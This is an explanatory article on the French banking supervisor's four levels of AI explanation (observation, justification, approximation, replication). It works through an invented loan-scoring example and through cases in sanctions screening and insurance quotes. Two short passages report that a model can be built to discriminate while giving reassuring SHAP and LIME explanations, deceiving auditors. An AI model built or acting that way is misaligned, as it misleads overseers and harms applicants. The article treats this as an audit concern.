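# Laurent Dupont's four levels of AI explanation for financial supervision

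## The 2020 paper and the problem it addressed

The four levels of explanation are a scale of how deeply an explanation accounts for an algorithm in banking or insurance. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) proposed the scale in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* while working for the French supervisor of banks and insurers, the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR). They called the levels observation, justification, approximation and replication. In their scheme, the level a firm should aim for depends mainly on who receives the explanation and on the risk involved. They used "artificial intelligence" to mean machine learning, in which software builds a model from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand.

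### The ACPR and Dupont's role

France created the ACPR in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, according to ActuIA. It operates with the Banque de France, whose governor chaired it in 2020. In its press release *Artificial intelligence* (2020), the ACPR lists its tasks as supervising banks and insurers, ensuring financial stability, protecting customers, and fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. It also has resolution powers, which let it deal with failing institutions. A credit model can therefore concern the ACPR both because bad scores can weaken the bank and because they can be unfair to applicants.

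The Fintech-Innovation Hub is the ACPR's point of contact for firms with new financial technology. According to *Olivier Fliche*, a biography of the Hub's director, the Hub also runs an industry forum with the AMF, the French markets regulator, and Fliche leads the ACPR's efforts to build better tools for its own supervisors.

Dupont was a senior data scientist at the Hub, according to *Les lundis de l’IA et de la finance* (2020), the ACPR's account of a conference on explainable AI that it held with the engineering school Télécom Paris on 9 November 2020. In his slides for that day, *Explicabilité de l’IA en finance* (2020), Dupont wrote that the Hub aimed to promote the controlled development of AI in finance and to prepare supervisors to inspect it. He created the scale with two other people. He did not sign the ACPR's first paper on AI in 2018, but he became the scale's public presenter,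 and he alone signed the ACPR's analysis of the comments on it.

### Why a learned model is harder to check

Under a written rule, a bank might refuse a consumer loan to anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of their income. An inspector can read that rule, compare it with the law and test it on a few files, and a clerk can tell a refused customer which condition she failed.

Now suppose the bank feeds software many thousands of past loans, marked to show which borrowers defaulted, and the software produces a model that estimates each new applicant's risk of default using criteria nobody wrote. Dupont (2022), in *Tech Sprint sur l’explicabilité des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle*, describes real models of this kind, which four banks supplied for an ACPR competition in the summer of 2021. One was a random forest with 322 input variables. A random forest is a collection of decision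 trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions, whose answers the software combines. An inspector can follow a single branch, but its questions may make little sense, such as the split at "age < 23.5 years" that Dupont and his co-authors mention. Because the model combines the answers of many trees, the clerk can't point to a single condition as the reason for a refusal.

Dupont and colleagues give two senses of the term "black box." In the strict sense, a model's inner workings are hidden from the observer, who sees only its inputs and outputs. By extension, the term also applies to a model that is open to inspection but too complex for anyone to understand, such as a deep neural network. Access to the code solves the first problem but does little for the second. The type of model alone doesn't determine how hard it is to understand. They point out that a random forest of several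 thousand trees is typically much harder to understand than a neural network of a dozen neurons.

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the bank refused a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all decisions, such as how much weight age carries across all applications. Either kind can be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after training, without changing the model. Most people think of post-hoc methods when they talk about explaining AI, partly because many of these methods only require supplying inputs to the model and observing its outputs.

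The best known is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables using the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. In an invented example with two variables, income and debt, a model gives the average applicant a 6% risk of default and one particular applicant 14%. Knowing only her income would raise the estimate from 6% to 9%, and knowing only her debt would raise it to 8%. SHAP averages each variable's effect over every order in which the variables could be added. Income adds 3 percentage points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second (from 8% to 14%), so its share is 4.5 points. Debt adds 2 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. The shares add up to the 8-point difference between her risk and the average.

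With 322 variables there are far too many orders to try, so software that can only query the model has to estimate the shares from samples. Dupont lists computing time among the obstacles that teams met in 2021. A worse problem is that someone can build a discriminatory model for which SHAP and a similar method, LIME, produce reassuring explanations, as Dylan Slack and others showed in an attack that the 2020 paper cites. So an auditor cannot take for granted the fidelity of an explanation, meaning how accurately it describes what the model does.

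For an input X with outcome Y, a counterfactual explanation is an input X′, as close as possible to X, for which the model gives a different outcome Y′. The refused applicant might be told how much higher their income would have had to be for the loan to be approved. This is far easier to act on than a list of 322 contributions. Dupont and colleagues describe counterfactuals as the only explanatory methods that involve causal relations. That is fair as a description of the model, since changing the income figure changes its answer, but it does not establish that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

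### From the 2018 paper to the 2019 workshops

The ACPR had taken up these questions in early 2018, after finding a rapidly growing number of AI projects in its studies of digital technology in banking and insurance. It set up a task force of trade associations, banks, insurers, start-ups and public authorities, including the data protection authority and the financial intelligence unit. Fliche and Yang (2018) wrote up the results in *Intelligence artificielle* that December. In its summary of that paper, *Artificial intelligence*, the ACPR reports that projects were often least advanced in the processes a supervisor would consider most sensitive, but that everything was in place for AI to spread quickly. It wanted practical work in the short term on minimum criteria for governing and controlling the new techniques, including ways to explain algorithms and prove them reliable.

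A first public consultation ran until 28 February 2019. Alongside it, the Hub talked to more than twenty interested parties, including technology providers and researchers, according to the ACPR's analysis of the responses (2019). Financial firms were particularly eager for regulatory guidance on AI.

The ACPR then held workshops. Its call for applications (2019) sought a few volunteer firms to work through real algorithms with its staff. The work ran from March 2019 to May 2020 and covered three topics. The first was money laundering and terrorist financing, where the firms used machine learning to help filter payments. The second was meant to be internal models, which banks and insurers use to calculate the capital they must hold, but the candidates proposed credit models instead, so no workshop studied a capital model as a whole. The third was customer protection, with an insurer that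 used a model to prefill home insurance quotes.

For each topic, the firm first presented its algorithm in a series of meetings. In the main workshops, data scientists from the firm and the ACPR then compared methods and went through the firm's source code and models together. The ACPR had stated in advance that this work was unconnected to its supervisory procedures. That presumably made it easier for firms to share their code, and it also means that the paper's appendix describes the algorithms without judging them. The evidence is first-hand and technical, but it comes from a handful of firms that chose to take part, and some of the models were still experimental.

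### Four principles, and why they conflict

The ACPR published the resulting paper on 11 June 2020. Dupont and colleagues proposed four principles for designing and evaluating an algorithm and compared them to the cardinal points of a compass.

Data management covers the data that go into a model and how the firm processes them before and after training. It includes complying with data protection law and checking for discriminatory bias. Performance is how well the model works, on both technical and business measures. A firm can break the rules by choosing the wrong measure. For example, if it tunes a sales model to maximise insurance revenue, it builds in the conflict of interest that the law on selling insurance exists to prevent. Stability means that the model keeps working as it did when the firm approved it, even as customers and data change. Explainability is the fourth principle, and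 the one that most distinguishes AI from older business processes. Dupont later added that it also stands out because internal control (the teams inside a firm that continuously check a process) and outside audit both depend on it. In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, Denis Beau (2025) still named explainability among the main risks of AI for the sector.

A firm usually cannot maximise all four at once. The conflict that gets the most attention is between performance and explainability, because the models that predict best are often the hardest to interpret. Stability can also conflict with the other aims. If a firm retrains its model regularly, the current version may no longer give the same answer when a customer contests a decision. The paper's remedy is to retrain less often or, failing that, to archive every version that has been in use. Explanations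 also involve a trade-off between clarity and fidelity, because one that a layperson can follow has to simplify.

People disagree about how hard a firm should try to avoid black boxes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models. In his November 2020 slides, Dupont proposed a sequence of fallbacks. A firm should first build a model that performs well, then look for an interpretable one that performs about equally well. If there is none, it should try to improve the interpretable model by comparing it with a challenger model, a second model built for the comparison. If that fails, it should combine interpretable and black-box models in a hybrid, and only then resort to post-hoc explanations. In every case, the firm should publish the performance of the best interpretable model, which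 would show outsiders how much accuracy it had gained by giving up interpretability. By 2022 he was describing a ban on black boxes as more often an ideal to work towards than a realistic goal.

### How an algorithm works and why it reached a result

Dupont and colleagues use "explainability" to cover two questions. The first is how the algorithm works, which roughly matches the everyday meaning of transparency. The second is why it reached a particular result, which they call "interpretation".

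Different people ask the "how" and "why" questions. In the ACPR's French original (2020), the "how" goes with auditability, meaning whether someone can examine and test the algorithm in practice. The "why" concerns the staff who work with the system, the customer affected by its decisions, and anyone who wants to know whether those decisions are socially and ethically acceptable, for example free of discrimination. The English translation mistakenly swaps the two lists. Dupont's slides and his 2022 report agree with the French.

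The loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and one sentence is enough. An auditor who periodically examines the algorithm in depth needs a full account of how the software grew its trees, which would be no use to the applicant. If the same algorithm has to be explained to both people, a firm cannot just label it "explainable". Someone has to specify how deep each explanation should go, and this need led to a scale.

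### A discussion document, open to comment

The ACPR issued the paper as a discussion document, not as law, and Dupont and colleagues described its recommendations as guidelines "sketched" for feedback. When the ACPR's chairman, François Villeroy de Galhau, announced it, he spoke of pushing the debate forward on issues "still outstanding". The law firm Gide (2020) told its readers that they could support, refine or complete the proposals. The ACPR's web page for *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, updated in February 2025, still presents the text as a discussion document subject to consultation. A bank could ignore the four levels without breaking any rule, although its duties under data protection, insurance and anti-money-laundering law applied whether or not it used AI. Banks still had good reason to read the paper carefully, because it set out what their own supervisor's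 staff considered an adequate explanation.

The consultation ran until 4 September 2020. The ACPR's questionnaire, *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (2020), contained 23 questions for financial firms, researchers, technology providers and other authorities. The questions followed the structure of the paper, from the respondent's experience with machine learning through the four principles to security, outsourcing and audit. Three dealt directly with the scale: whether the levels were clearly defined, whether four was the right number and the levels covered the whole range of uses in finance, and whether the levels suggested for particular cases were suitable. The last question was about which explanatory methods firms used, and whether the choice varied with the recipient and the risk.

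The questionnaire drew 26 written responses from banks, technology providers, consultancies, trade associations and academic institutes. The responses averaged 18 pages, and nearly all covered every question. The Hub also held about ten telephone interviews. *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (Dupont, 2020) describes the number of responses as rather low and attributes this mainly to the breadth of the questionnaire. It says the ACPR should have made it clearer that partial answers were welcome. It adds that some organisations did not respond because they had no objection to the principles, and that some trade associations failed to merge their members' views into one reply.

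That account is candid, but Dupont is one of the paper's three authors and was summarising comments on his own work. The responses are long and informed, and come from organisations with the staff to write 18 pages about machine learning. His list of respondents includes no consumer group, though customers are among the people who should receive explanations under the scale.

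## What each of the four levels requires

Dupont and colleagues define each explanation level by a question and the methods that can answer it. An examiner needs more access at each higher level, from an information sheet at level 1 to the full code, data and parameters at level 4.

An invented loan refusal illustrates the differences. Suppose a bank uses a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. Its three variables are the applicant's debt-to-income ratio in per cent (D), the number of missed payments (M) and the years in the current job (J). The score is

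z = −3 + 0.06 × D + 0.8 × M − 0.1 × J

and the estimated probability of default is 1/(1 + e^−z). The bank refuses anyone whose probability exceeds 0.5, which means anyone whose score is above zero. (A real bank would set the limit much lower, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic easy.) One applicant has a ratio of 45%, one missed payment and two years in her job. Her score is −3 + 2.7 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.574, so the bank refuses her.

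### Explanation level 1: observation

In the ACPR's French original, the question at this level is what the algorithm does and what it is for. The English translation has "How does the algorithm work?", which is also the question for explanation level 3, so the English text can confuse readers.

An examiner can answer by feeding in data and observing the results, or by reading an information sheet on the algorithm, the model and the data. Neither requires opening the code or the data themselves. In the example, the examiner might read that the bank estimates the risk of default with a logistic regression on three variables, trained on its past loans. An examiner observing the results would notice that refusals become more common as debt rises, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the bank refused her.

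Researchers had already proposed standard formats for such sheets, but Dupont and colleagues considered these formats too technical for customers and better suited to the people who build or monitor a model. According to Dupont's analysis for the ACPR, respondents to the consultation thought explanation level 1 mattered little and would mostly serve people who were curious about a model but had no real need to understand it.

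### Explanation level 2: justification

An explanation at this level says why the algorithm produces a result, either in general or in one case. It is usually a simplified version of material from levels 3 and 4, perhaps with a counterfactual explanation. For example, if the applicant's ratio had been 40%, her score would have been zero and her probability 0.5, which is within the limit. The bank can therefore tell her that it would have accepted her at 40%.

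It could also tell her that it would have accepted her with no missed payments, or with five years in her job. All three statements are true. A counterfactual is supposed to be as close as possible to the real application, but there is no natural way to compare a point of debt with a year of employment. Dupont and colleagues mention methods that favour the variables a person can most easily change. By that standard the debt ratio is probably the best choice, since she can't undo a missed payment and would need three more years to reach five in her job.

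Some respondents objected to counterfactuals altogether. Banks often keep the exact inputs to their credit scores secret so that applicants can't tailor false declarations to them. One respondent also doubted that customers would accept an explanation based on one or two variables, and preferred to give them a general description of the algorithm and their position on the scoring scale. Another argued that counterfactuals protect trade secrets because they reveal only part of the mechanism. This is true of a single counterfactual, but anyone who knew that the bank used a weighted sum of these three variables could work out the whole refusal rule from three well-chosen ones.

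The second route is to train the model to produce its own justifications. The English version garbles the sentence describing this route, but the French is clear. In one method, TED, people attach a reason to every past decision in the training data, and the model learns to predict the reason along with the result. For a credit model, someone would have to write reasons for thousands of past loan decisions. Worse, the model would learn to imitate those reasons, which may not be the factors that determine its score. No respondent reported training a model to produce justifications, so in practice explanation level 2 depends on simplifying a deeper explanation.

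Dupont and colleagues advise firms not to let staff define or formulate the algorithm's explanations, because simplified wording may misrepresent the real factors and hide the algorithm's defects.

### Explanation level 3: approximation

The question at this level is how the algorithm works. Dupont and colleagues call the answer "often inductive", meaning that the examiner generalises from the cases examined. The two methods they list are applying explanatory tools such as SHAP to the trained model and analysing the structure of the algorithm, the model and the data. Structural analysis is most useful when the algorithm combines several components. For example, one model in the ACPR's 2021 competition, described in Dupont's report, used a logistic regression to combine a random forest with another tree-based model. An examiner with full access could study each part separately, but the competing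 teams could only query the models and found it extremely difficult to infer how the banks had trained them.

For the refused applicant, SHAP compares her with an average applicant, whose score is −1.74 and whose probability of default is about 15%.

| Variable | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.90 |
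| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Years in job | 2 | 7 | −0.1 | 0.50 |

The contributions add up to 2.04, the difference between 0.3 and −1.74. They are exact because the score is a plain sum, so the order in which the variables enter makes no difference. They also depend on whom the bank compares her with, so even with the same model, the figures would change if the bank used its average accepted customer instead.

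With a random forest, the contributions would usually be estimates, and the model's designer could have built it to deceive SHAP.

### Explanation level 4: replication

An explanation at the highest level addresses how to prove that the algorithm works correctly. Dupont and colleagues require a line-by-line review of the source code, a full analysis of every dataset used, and an examination of the model and its parameters. In the example, the auditor reruns the training code on the bank's past loans and gets the same four numbers: −3, 0.06, 0.8 and −0.1. She then enters the applicant's details and gets 0.574.

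Reading the code can also reveal things that the contributions don't show. Suppose the program enters zero whenever an applicant leaves the job question blank. That person's score is then 0.7 higher than if the program had assumed the average of seven years. This is a realistic worry because the models in the 2021 competition also filled in missing values, some by fairly crude rules.

However, rerunning the code does not fully answer the question. If the bank had marked the wrong loans as defaults, the code would reproduce the wrong weights and the same 0.574, and only the review of the data could reveal the error.

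Some firms already did part of this work. At the banking group in the credit-scoring workshop, the designers sent a separate validation team the documentation and the entire source code, and that team reran the training, testing and validation. Other firms wrote their algorithm in several programming languages, sometimes three, a technique software engineers use for critical components. If the versions agree, a coding error in one of them is unlikely, but all of them could still share a bad assumption.

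Dupont and colleagues say replication means reproducing the model's behaviour identically. It doesn't require fully understanding the model's inner workings, which they accept may be impossible for deep neural networks. In Télécom Paris' *The ACPR’s guidelines on explainability* (2020), the researcher Astrid Bertrand concluded that even black boxes could satisfy explanation level 4. She considered this a major clarification, because many compliance professionals had wondered whether banks could use black boxes for critical functions.

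Her reading fits the text, but it has the odd consequence that an auditor could learn less about why a refusal was made from the highest explanation level than from a good justification at level 2. The auditor can rerun a neural network and list all its parameters without being able to give a reason for any single refusal.

Replication is also hard. Even a logistic regression relies on several software libraries that the bank did not write. Reviewing them is difficult if their code is open and impossible if it is closed. The same problem arises at explanation level 3 when the examiner has to review code. It is worse for more sophisticated algorithms, which also tend to need a higher explanation level. Dupont and colleagues mention certifying ready-made components as a possible remedy, as already happens with security software.

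Randomness also makes results hard to reproduce. A random forest trains its trees on random samples, so a second run gives a different forest unless the firm has recorded how the software drew the samples. A consulting firm that took part in the workshops had trouble reproducing its early results but later solved the problem. Respondents added that cloud providers may change the version of a component or model without notice, which prevents anyone from replaying an old decision.

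One respondent thought an outside auditor should receive everything needed to rerun the model, including the versioned code, the training and validation data, the model's settings and the decision threshold. Another pointed out that keeping decision logs and data for this purpose conflicts with data protection law's limits on storage.

### Simplicity against fidelity

The loan example also shows how clarity and fidelity conflict. The statement about the 40% ratio is true and easy to act on, but it leaves out that the applicant's short time in the job counted against her almost as much as the missed payment did.

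The bank could show her the whole table if it had three variables, but with 322 it has to leave most of them out. Dupont's 2022 report cites the usual advice from cognitive science to present three to five blocks of information, and always fewer than seven. Teams in the competition grouped variables by topic, or by whether they moved in the same direction. Topics are easier to follow, but some variables don't clearly belong to one (housing status could be financial or personal), and a single topic can contain variables that behave differently.

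A more precise method keeps only a small group of variables that would preserve the decision with a chosen probability. In the loan example, a ratio of 45% and one missed payment lead to refusal for anyone with less than five years in their job. If 60% of applicants had less than five years, an explanation that left out time in the job would preserve the decision with 60% probability. That is probably too low, so the bank should mention time in the job as well. The bank can at least see how much accuracy it loses by shortening the explanation.

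Several respondents cared more about whether people could use an explanation. One from the insurance sector reported that faithful, technical explanations of single decisions often left staff and policyholders dissatisfied. This respondent preferred explanations based on events in the customer's life. Another warned that people are too easily persuaded, because the most convincing explanations tell a story, even if that makes them less complete or faithful. A firm that tests its explanations only on customer satisfaction therefore risks choosing incomplete or inaccurate ones, so it also needs to check them against the model.

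### Whether a level belongs to an explanation or a model

Dupont and colleagues insist that a level describes an explanation, not a model. A bank can explain a decision tree at level 4 by setting out all its branches, or at level 1 by stating that it is a decision tree with certain inputs. The level 1 explanation may be enough when nobody needs to see the details, or when the bank must not disclose them.

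In their section on audits, however, they give every algorithm a "maximum explainability level". This could mean the deepest explanation that anyone can produce for the algorithm, given its complexity and the available access. But in the same passage they write about the level that a firm's risk policy has assigned, and advise auditors to check whether a low one is compatible with the risks. These are different, since the loan model allows a level 4 explanation even if the bank's policy requires only level 2.

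The audit section links explanation levels 3 and 4 to analysis of the source code and the model, and recommends black-box methods particularly for algorithms at levels 1 and 2. Yet the definition of level 3 refers to a list of methods that includes SHAP, which works without access to the code. It is therefore unclear whether a SHAP table alone is enough for level 3.

Part of the difficulty comes from using one scale for all the qualities of an explanation. Dupont and colleagues say an ideal explanation should be accurate, comprehensive, comprehensible, concise, actionable, robust and reusable, but they admit that no explanation can have all seven qualities. For example, the counterfactual about the debt ratio is concise and actionable but far from comprehensive, while the full code is comprehensive but useless to the applicant. In a footnote, they call the single scale "an over-simplification",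 meant to help designers choose a target but not to replace a fuller analysis.

### What respondents thought of the scale

Respondents mostly agreed with the definitions and the number of levels, although some would have preferred three. They liked that the levels differed in kind and not just in quantity.

They most often had difficulty distinguishing explanation levels 2 and 3, which they considered the two most important. Many didn't see how a justification could consist of simplified results from the level above. Some suggested that explanation level 2 might be superfluous, or that it should have a simple and a detailed version. The loan example supports their concerns, because the table of contributions explains why the bank refused the applicant, which is the purpose of explanation level 2, but comes from a method listed under explanation level 3.

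Respondents set explanation level 4 apart from the other levels, seeing it as more like a test of correct implementation or an audit trail than an explanation. According to Dupont's shorter summary for the ACPR, some called it unattainable in practice and closer to quality assurance. Some also feared that it would lead to excessive demands, such as access to a supplier's code, without helping the people affected. They were right that it doesn't help the applicant, who gains nothing from seeing the same result, 0.574, a second time, but it does help an auditor, who no longer has to rely on the bank's account.

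A few respondents questioned whether the levels should be ranked, since they seemed complementary. The definitions are cumulative, so an examiner at explanation level 4 also uses the methods of the other three. But the extra work at level 4 answers a different question, whether the code runs correctly, and it is hard to see why proof of that should count as a "deeper" answer to why the bank refused someone.

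Several respondents also wanted the scale to account for how stable the explanations are. Some methods rely on highly improbable data points, and some give radically different explanations for two nearly identical cases. In the loan example, raising the ratio from 45% to 46% changes its contribution only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.96, as it should. A method that instead attributed the decision to the job after such a small change would be unreliable, but none of the four definitions takes this into account. Dupont wrote that these respondents were right to raise the point.

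Almost all respondents asked for worked examples. One suggestion was a refused loan, with an information notice and a separate explanation for data scientists. Dupont repeated the four definitions unchanged in his 2022 report.

### Choosing a model that can be explained

Much of this becomes easier if the firm picks a simple model, and Dupont ranks interpretable models ahead of post-hoc explanations in his November 2020 slides. If the three-variable regression performed about as well as the most accurate model the invented bank could build, the bank could use the same four numbers for the counterfactual, the contributions and the rerun.

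If the regression did not perform well enough, the bank could use a hybrid model like those of the consulting firm from the workshops. That firm compared a logistic regression with more advanced models and found that 20% of the population accounted for 80% of the prediction error. An expert then wrote simple rules for the groups that the regression had misclassified. To explain a decision, the firm gave the regression's SHAP contributions and any rule that had changed the result.

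The accuracy a bank gains from a more complex model varies widely. The banking group in the credit-scoring workshop evaluated its models using the Gini score, which measures how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. Switching from a traditional model to machine learning raised the score by only a few points for household equipment loans, but by as much as 23 points for some models that had performed poorly before. Even the small gains generally reduced expected losses significantly, so a bank might be reluctant to give them up for a model it could explain more easily.

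## How the recipient and the risk determine the level

Dupont and colleagues tie the level of explanation to its recipient and to the risk of letting an algorithm take over a process that people used to control. They acknowledge other factors but discuss only these two.

For each use of AI, Dupont and his co-authors expect the firm to identify first which processes the AI affects and what role the algorithm plays in them, then who will receive the explanation and what the risks are. Everyone involved in governing the algorithm has to agree on the resulting level of explanation.

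### The recipient

Recipients differ in how much they know about models and the business, and in why they want an explanation. A customer usually wants to check that the firm has treated her fairly. She can't be expected to know how the algorithm or the sales process works, so Dupont and colleagues recommend a simple explanation, but it must still give real reasons. For example, an insurer must tell a prospective customer why it is offering her one policy and not another, and the reasons must relate to her needs.

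Internal control teams need a functional explanation because they want to know whether the process works. Suppose an insurer uses an algorithm to make compensation offers automatically. The team would monitor how many claims lead to an offer, how many the algorithm passes to staff, and how many customers dispute the outcome. If the number of offers suddenly rose, the team would need to know which kinds of claim the algorithm had started to accept, but it would not need the details of the code.

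An auditor needs a technical explanation, because she has to establish that the algorithm matches its specifications and complies with the law. She examines how the firm built the model and whether it discriminates. Accuracy matters more to her than ease of reading.

### The risk

Dupont and colleagues' main example of a high-risk process is asset freezing, in which banks block the funds of people and organisations on sanctions lists. Under the *Lignes directrices gel des avoirs* (2026), joint guidelines of the ACPR and the French Treasury, banks have an obligation of result. A bank breaches this obligation if it lets a listed person's money through, however good its software is.

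AI adds to the risk because internal control and auditors now have to compare the algorithm's results with those of the staff it replaces. Dupont and colleagues therefore consider the risk highest for these two groups, and more moderate for an analyst who uses the algorithm every day but carries out the same checks as before.

Risks can also differ within one insurer. If a model helps to calculate the capital the insurer must hold, an error could make the company look safer than it is. If a model helps to sell policies, the law requires the insurer to give customers reasons. But if a model only sorts customers into groups before the insurer sells to them, the insurer mainly needs accuracy, and Dupont and colleagues expect less explanation.

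Keeping a person in the process creates another risk, that staff may follow the algorithm even when it is wrong because they could be held responsible for overruling it. To overrule it sensibly, they need to understand why it produced its result. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about how much freedom staff should have. According to Dupont's analysis for the ACPR, some wanted people to question the algorithm's results, but one reported that advisers dealing with customers remotely judged risk no better than the AI did, and that their overrides led to riskier decisions.

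### The ten assignments

Dupont and colleagues apply the two factors to four uses of AI. They based the levels on an initial analysis of the market.

Banks also number their control teams by level, and these levels can be confused with the explanation levels. Level-1 teams review alerts first and pass the ones they can't resolve to the compliance staff in level-2 teams. An analyst in a level-2 team gets explanation level 1.

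| Use of AI | Recipient | Context | Risk | Explanation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance compensation offers | Customer | Compensation process | Customer dissatisfaction | 1 |
| Insurance compensation offers | Internal control | Daily oversight | Operational and financial risk, failure to honour the contract | 2 |
| Insurance compensation offers | Auditor | Evaluation of the algorithm | Operational and financial risk, failure to honour the contract | 3 |
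| Prefilled insurance quotes | Customer | Online quote request | Misinformation, failure to meet the duty to inform, discrimination | 2 |
| Prefilled insurance quotes | Internal control or internal auditor | Compliance check | Misinformation, failure to meet the duty to inform, discrimination | 3 |
| Solvency margins | Validation team | Validation of the model and its update policy | Model error, non-compliance | 4 |
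| Solvency margins | Administrative, management and supervisory bodies | Approval of the model | Model error, non-compliance | 2 |
| Asset-freezing alerts | Alert analyst (level-2 team) | Alert analysis | None, if the algorithm doesn't change the analyst's method | 1 |
| Asset-freezing alerts | Internal control | Continuous monitoring | Missed matches, false alarms, breach of the obligation of result | 2 |
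| Asset-freezing alerts | Auditor | Periodic inspection | Missed matches, false alarms, breach of the obligation of result | 3 |

The "supervisory bodies" in the solvency rows are part of the firm. EU insurance law uses almost the same phrase for bodies such as an insurer's board. Under *Responsibilities of the administrative, management or supervisory bodies*, a page in the rulebook of the European insurance authority (EIOPA), these bodies approve the application for an internal model before the insurer sends it to the supervisory authorities.

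The table has no row for the external supervisor. Dupont and colleagues cover it in their section on audits, where they apply the same principles to a firm's internal auditors and the supervisor's inspectors. An ACPR inspector would therefore presumably need a level 3 explanation for compensation offers and asset freezing. However, the table lists only an internal auditor for quotes and no auditor for solvency models, even though an insurer can't use a solvency model without the supervisor's approval.

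The two solvency rows have the same risks, but the validation team gets explanation level 4 and the board gets level 2, so the difference comes from the recipient. The level also varies with risk for the same recipient. Customers get a higher level for a quote than for a compensation offer because the insurer has legal duties to inform them before a sale.

Internal control fits this pattern less well. Dupont and colleagues assign it explanation level 3 for home insurance quotes but only level 2 for asset freezing, which they single out as especially risky. The reason may be that the table's row for quotes combines internal control with internal auditors. Dupont and colleagues give no rule for converting a risk into a level, so a firm whose use of AI isn't in the table has to reason by analogy.

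### Sanctions screening

The asset-freezing rows correspond to one of the ACPR's workshops. A bank already had software that compared payment messages with sanctions lists and raised alerts. Such software usually has to accept inexact matches, because names from other alphabets can be spelled in several ways, so it also flags many innocent people with similar names. A level-1 team checked the alerts first and passed those it couldn't resolve to a level-2 team, which could release the payment, reject it or report a possible namesake to the authorities.

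The bank trained a neural network to pick out the most sensitive alerts and send them straight to level 2. The network used features such as how similar two names sound, parts of the address and the meaning of any free text in the message. In the bank's tests, this cut the level-1 team's workload by about 10% and slightly increased the level-2 team's. The project was still experimental.

The analyst doesn't need to know why the network sent her an alert. Suppose a payment is addressed to Viktor Hallin, and the list includes a Victor Hallin born in 1961. If she confirms that the payee was born in 1990, she can dismiss the alert without knowing anything about neural networks. Dupont and colleagues also note that the bank has no duty to justify the network's decisions to an individual.

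The design limits the damage from some errors. If the network overlooks a sensitive alert, the level-1 team still receives it, as it would have before, so the error only causes a delay. But if the network sends too many alerts to level 2, the compliance staff may fall behind. This is also a legal problem, since the ACPR cites a decision of its sanctions committee that taking several days or weeks to process alerts is incompatible with the duty to freeze assets without delay. The bank also needs enough level-1 staff to take over all the alerts if the network fails.

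Internal control needs more explanation than the analyst does, because it must check whether the new process misses people it should have caught. At this bank, level-1 analysts kept labeling transactions in parallel with the network, which let the bank compare the network's results with theirs and gave it new training data.

The level-2 analysts decided what to do with each payment and were also responsible for checking that the network behaved properly. According to the table, they would need explanation level 1 for the first job and probably level 2 for the second. Giving both jobs to the same analysts also fits poorly with Dupont and colleagues' view that the people who use an algorithm's results should not monitor it.

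A second bank used machine learning to find suspicious transactions, a different task because there is no list to check against. Its model sent extra alerts directly to level 2 about customers whom the existing rules hadn't flagged in the previous three months. Compliance staff relied on explanations when deciding whether to pursue an alert. Simple tables of SHAP values soon proved inadequate, so the bank built a graphical interface to make the values easier to interpret. After the bank introduced the model, the share of alerts that led to a report to Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit, doubled.

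The table has no row for this use. Explanation level 1 is reasonable for an analyst who can check the answer independently, but the second bank's analysts needed the model's reasons to judge whether a customer's behaviour was suspicious.

### Prefilled home insurance quotes

In the customer protection workshop, an insurer prefilled home insurance quotes for people who already had another policy with it, such as car insurance. Its model used the customer's postal and email addresses, data on buildings and official statistics about the neighbourhood. It predicted, in order, whether the home was a house or an apartment, whether the customer owned it, how many rooms it had, whether she would want to insure valuables, and when the home was built. Each prediction fed into the next, so an early mistake could cause later ones.

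For the first three variables, the model was right 90% of the time, allowing an error of one room. If the customer doesn't notice a mistake, she unintentionally makes a false declaration. This could lead to a dispute when she makes a claim, and she could argue that the insurer had failed to advise her properly.

The insurer thought it was more important to ask customers to confirm the data than to give them an explanation. When a customer opened the quote, a pop-up window told her to check the information and correct any errors. However, customers who receive a quote get explanation level 2 in the table.

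The insurer's argument works well for facts about the home. If the insurer wrongly assumes that a customer lives in an apartment, it could explain that most homes in her area are apartments, but she knows what kind of home she has and can correct the mistake without that explanation.

The insurer initially ticked the option to insure valuables in every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. The insurer then let the model decide whether to tick the box. That 60% suggests that many customers check their quotes, but it doesn't show whether the other 40% wanted the cover or overlooked it. Whether to buy the cover depends on what the customer owns and how much risk she is willing to take, and a reason for the model's choice could help her decide. Dupont and colleagues also warn that customers may treat a suggestion from an effective algorithm as advice, even if nobody designed it to give any.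 Explanation level 2 therefore makes more sense for the options in a quote than for the facts.

The insurer wanted explanations for the staff who monitor the system and check its compliance, particularly of the model's mistakes. Even mistakes in the customer's favour can become expensive if they accumulate. This supports a higher level for internal control, but the level 3 in the table is an untested proposal, because the workshop did not explore whether the insurer could explain the model's decisions for internal control or an external audit.

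### What a level means for an audit

The explanation level a firm assigns to an algorithm also helps the auditor choose between reviewing the code and model (levels 3 and 4) and testing from outside (levels 1 and 2). A code review requires access, so Dupont and colleagues want firms that outsource their AI to make sure both they and the supervisor can see the code, models and data.

The auditor should check whether a low level is justified. If an insurer assigned level 1 to a model that recommends policies to customers, she could object immediately, because the insurer has to give those customers reasons for the recommendations.

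It isn't clear how often auditors would skip the code review. Each of the four algorithms in the table has at least one recipient who needs a level 3 or 4 explanation. If the highest level any recipient needs determines the audit, an auditor would review the code of all four, and black-box tests alone would be enough only for less sensitive uses, perhaps marketing.

In one black-box test, the auditor runs the algorithm on benchmark data chosen to stress it. The data can be real, artificial or a mixture. For sanctions screening, an auditor could create artificial payments to people on the sanctions list, misspell their names and count how many payments the system catches. In another test, the auditor builds a challenger model and compares it with the firm's own.

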